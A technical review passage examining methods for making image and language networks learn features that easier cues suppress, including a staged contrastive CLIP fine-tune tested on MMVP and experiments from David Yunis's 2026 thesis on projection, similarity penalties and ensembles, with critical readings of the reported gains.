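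The method trains an encoder as usual and groups the images by the similarity of their embeddings. It then trains another encoder, taking each anchor's negatives only from the anchor's own group. This pushes the new encoder towards cues that the earlier one missed. After several such stages, the method joins the embeddings from all the encoders into one long vector.

The researchers first tried this on small encoders trained from scratch. In their CIFAR-MNIST images, the digit is a fourth channel laid over a photograph, and its class is unrelated to the photograph's, unlike in MNIST-CIFAR. After three stages, probe accuracy on the photographs was 87%, compared with 29% for ordinary SimCLR, and accuracy on the digits stayed at 99%. In a longer run with only two groups per stage, the encoder ignored the photographs until stage 5, when it abruptly switched to them and became worse at digits.

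For CLIP, they started from OpenAI's pretrained model and fine-tuned the last six blocks of its image encoder in three further stages, using about 12 million captioned images. They tested the result on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP encodes similarly despite a visible difference.

| Image encoder | Original CLIP | After one further stage | All four encoders joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | 20.0% | 29.6% | 32.6% |
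| ResNet-50 | 19.3% | 20.7% | 24.4% |

These gains are smaller than they look. Accuracy on each of the benchmark's nine attributes is a multiple of one fifteenth, which implies 135 questions in total. The larger model therefore answered 17 more questions correctly and the smaller one only seven more. The benchmark also consists of pairs chosen because CLIP confuses them, so a model that differs from CLIP in almost any respect might do better on them.

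The comparison also doesn't include a CLIP model tuned on the same captions with ordinary negatives, so the additional data and training could account for part of the gain, especially in the larger model, which made about three quarters of its gain after a single stage.

Even a large, well-controlled gain would not show that another cue had suppressed the missing one. Knowing which way a rabbit faces helps CLIP match images with captions only if the captions mention it. If they rarely do, CLIP might not have learned direction even without competition from other cues. With the new method, the larger model's accuracy on orientation and direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%, while its accuracy on colour and appearance doubled from 40% to 80%. The method may have recovered suppressed cues for colour, but there is no sign that it did so for direction.

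### Finding missed features by training again

The gain in CLIP may also come from joining four encoders in the final model. David Yunis's 2026 thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, shows why this matters. It tests several ways of making a new network learn what earlier ones missed and compares them with simply combining several networks trained from different random weights.

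Yunis began with MNIST-CIFAR and a four-layer network with 256 units per hidden layer. Singular value decomposition ranks the input patterns to which each weight matrix responds most strongly. After training a network, he saved the top three patterns for every layer except the last. He then trained a new network that could not use them, by replacing each gradient ∇W with

∇W(I − VVᵀ),

where the columns of V are the saved patterns and I is the identity matrix. He also removed these patterns from the weights themselves. After each round he saved three more patterns per layer, so by round 50 the network had to do without 147 of them.

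In the early rounds, swapping the digit for one from the other class caused errors on nearly every image, and swapping the photograph had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photograph caused errors on over 60% of the images, and swapping the digit did so on fewer than half. The later networks therefore relied more on the photographs than on the digits, although they also made more mistakes on ordinary test images.

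This shows that even a small network can learn something from the photographs when no better cue is available. It is less informative about why the first network ignored them. Yunis explains that the procedure eventually destroys the signal from the digits, so, like the control in which Shah and colleagues deleted the easy cue, it does not establish the cause.

The evidence that the later networks represent vehicles better is also weak. Probes on five networks from early rounds distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for late rounds, with an uncertainty of 3.9 points on the late figure. Shah and colleagues reported 68.9% for a linear classifier on the photographs, so the late networks' middle layers may be little more useful to a linear probe than the pixels are.

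Yunis also tried Muon, an optimiser that gives relatively larger updates to weak directions in the gradient, and networks trained with it still did not use the photographs. Muon should have helped if the photographs' gradient were merely small, so this result counts somewhat against a simple version of starvation. But Muon also amplifies random noise in the gradient, which may have masked the useful part.

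He then trained ResNet-18 networks, which have 11 million parameters, on ten ImageNet classes and fitted probes on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each row of the table describes a combination of several networks, except the row for the single wide network.

| Networks | Probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide (181 million parameters) | 25.1% |
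| Ordinary networks with different random weights | 29.8% |
| Networks trained with the projection method | 30.4% |
| Networks trained with a penalty on similarity | 35.7% |

The projection method, which had worked on MNIST-CIFAR, did not outperform ordinary random ensembles by more than chance could explain. Networks trained with the method were about as similar to one another as networks trained without it. Yunis suggests that a network can avoid the forbidden patterns and still learn the same features, for instance by rearranging those features among its units.

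He therefore penalised similarity directly, using linear CKA. To compute it, one centres each network's representations and makes a table of the dot products between the representations of every pair of examples. If K and L are the tables for two networks, the networks' similarity is tr(KL)/(‖K‖‖L‖), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. Rearranging a network's units doesn't change this number. He trained each new network with its usual loss plus a penalty on its similarity to a randomly chosen earlier one.

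The gain of about six points over random ensembles is large, though Yunis tried many settings to choose the penalty's strength and the layers it applied to. The gain suggests that ordinary training runs miss useful features of natural images. But ImageNet has no labelled pair of cues, so the result doesn't show that an easier cue had suppressed those features.

None of these gains carried over to language modelling. Yunis trained ensembles of six small eight-layer transformers on simple stories and tested them on Wikipedia articles in simple English. Random ensembles had a cross-entropy loss of 7.68, where lower is better.

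| Method | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Random ensemble | 7.68 |
| Penalty on similar representations, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Reward for different predictions, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on words that an earlier model got wrong | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on words that an earlier model was unsure about | 7.65 |

The uncertainty was between 0.01 and 0.05 for every method, and Yunis reports no significant improvement from any of them. Two other ways of weighting the models within an ensemble did not help either. Yunis writes in his chapter summary that the benefits of diversity losses extend to language modelling, but the results support the weaker claim that an ensemble of ordinary small models did better on unfamiliar text than a single wider model.

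In the language models, the similarity penalty made the representations less alike, but the gradients of the word-prediction loss at those layers remained about as similar as before. Yunis takes this as a sign that the models had reduced the penalty without changing what they predicted. The test was also very hard for such small models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a loss of 7.68 is equivalent to guessing among about 2,000 equally likely words or word pieces. The failure of these methods is therefore weak evidence about what large language models fail to learn.

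All of Yunis's networks were small and started from random weights. The studies of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-3 and CLIP used larger models, but none planted two cues in a large model's pretraining data and compared the result with a run in which the easy cue was uninformative. They therefore did not test whether suppression occurs during large-scale pretraining.

Language models may show less starvation because much of any text remains hard to predict, which keeps the average slope of the loss well above zero. Starvation could still occur for words that an easy cue already predicts, but other passages may require the same harder skill and provide the gradient needed to learn it.

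Pretraining a model as small as Yunis's twice takes little compute, so a researcher could begin to test this on such models. She could add stories to the training data whose last word depends on an earlier event, and put a marker at the start of each that also identifies the word. In a second run, she would assign the markers at random. If probes decoded the earlier event less accurately after the run with informative markers, the marker would have suppressed it. She could then add ordinary stories that require tracking the same kind of event and measure how many are needed to remove the effect.
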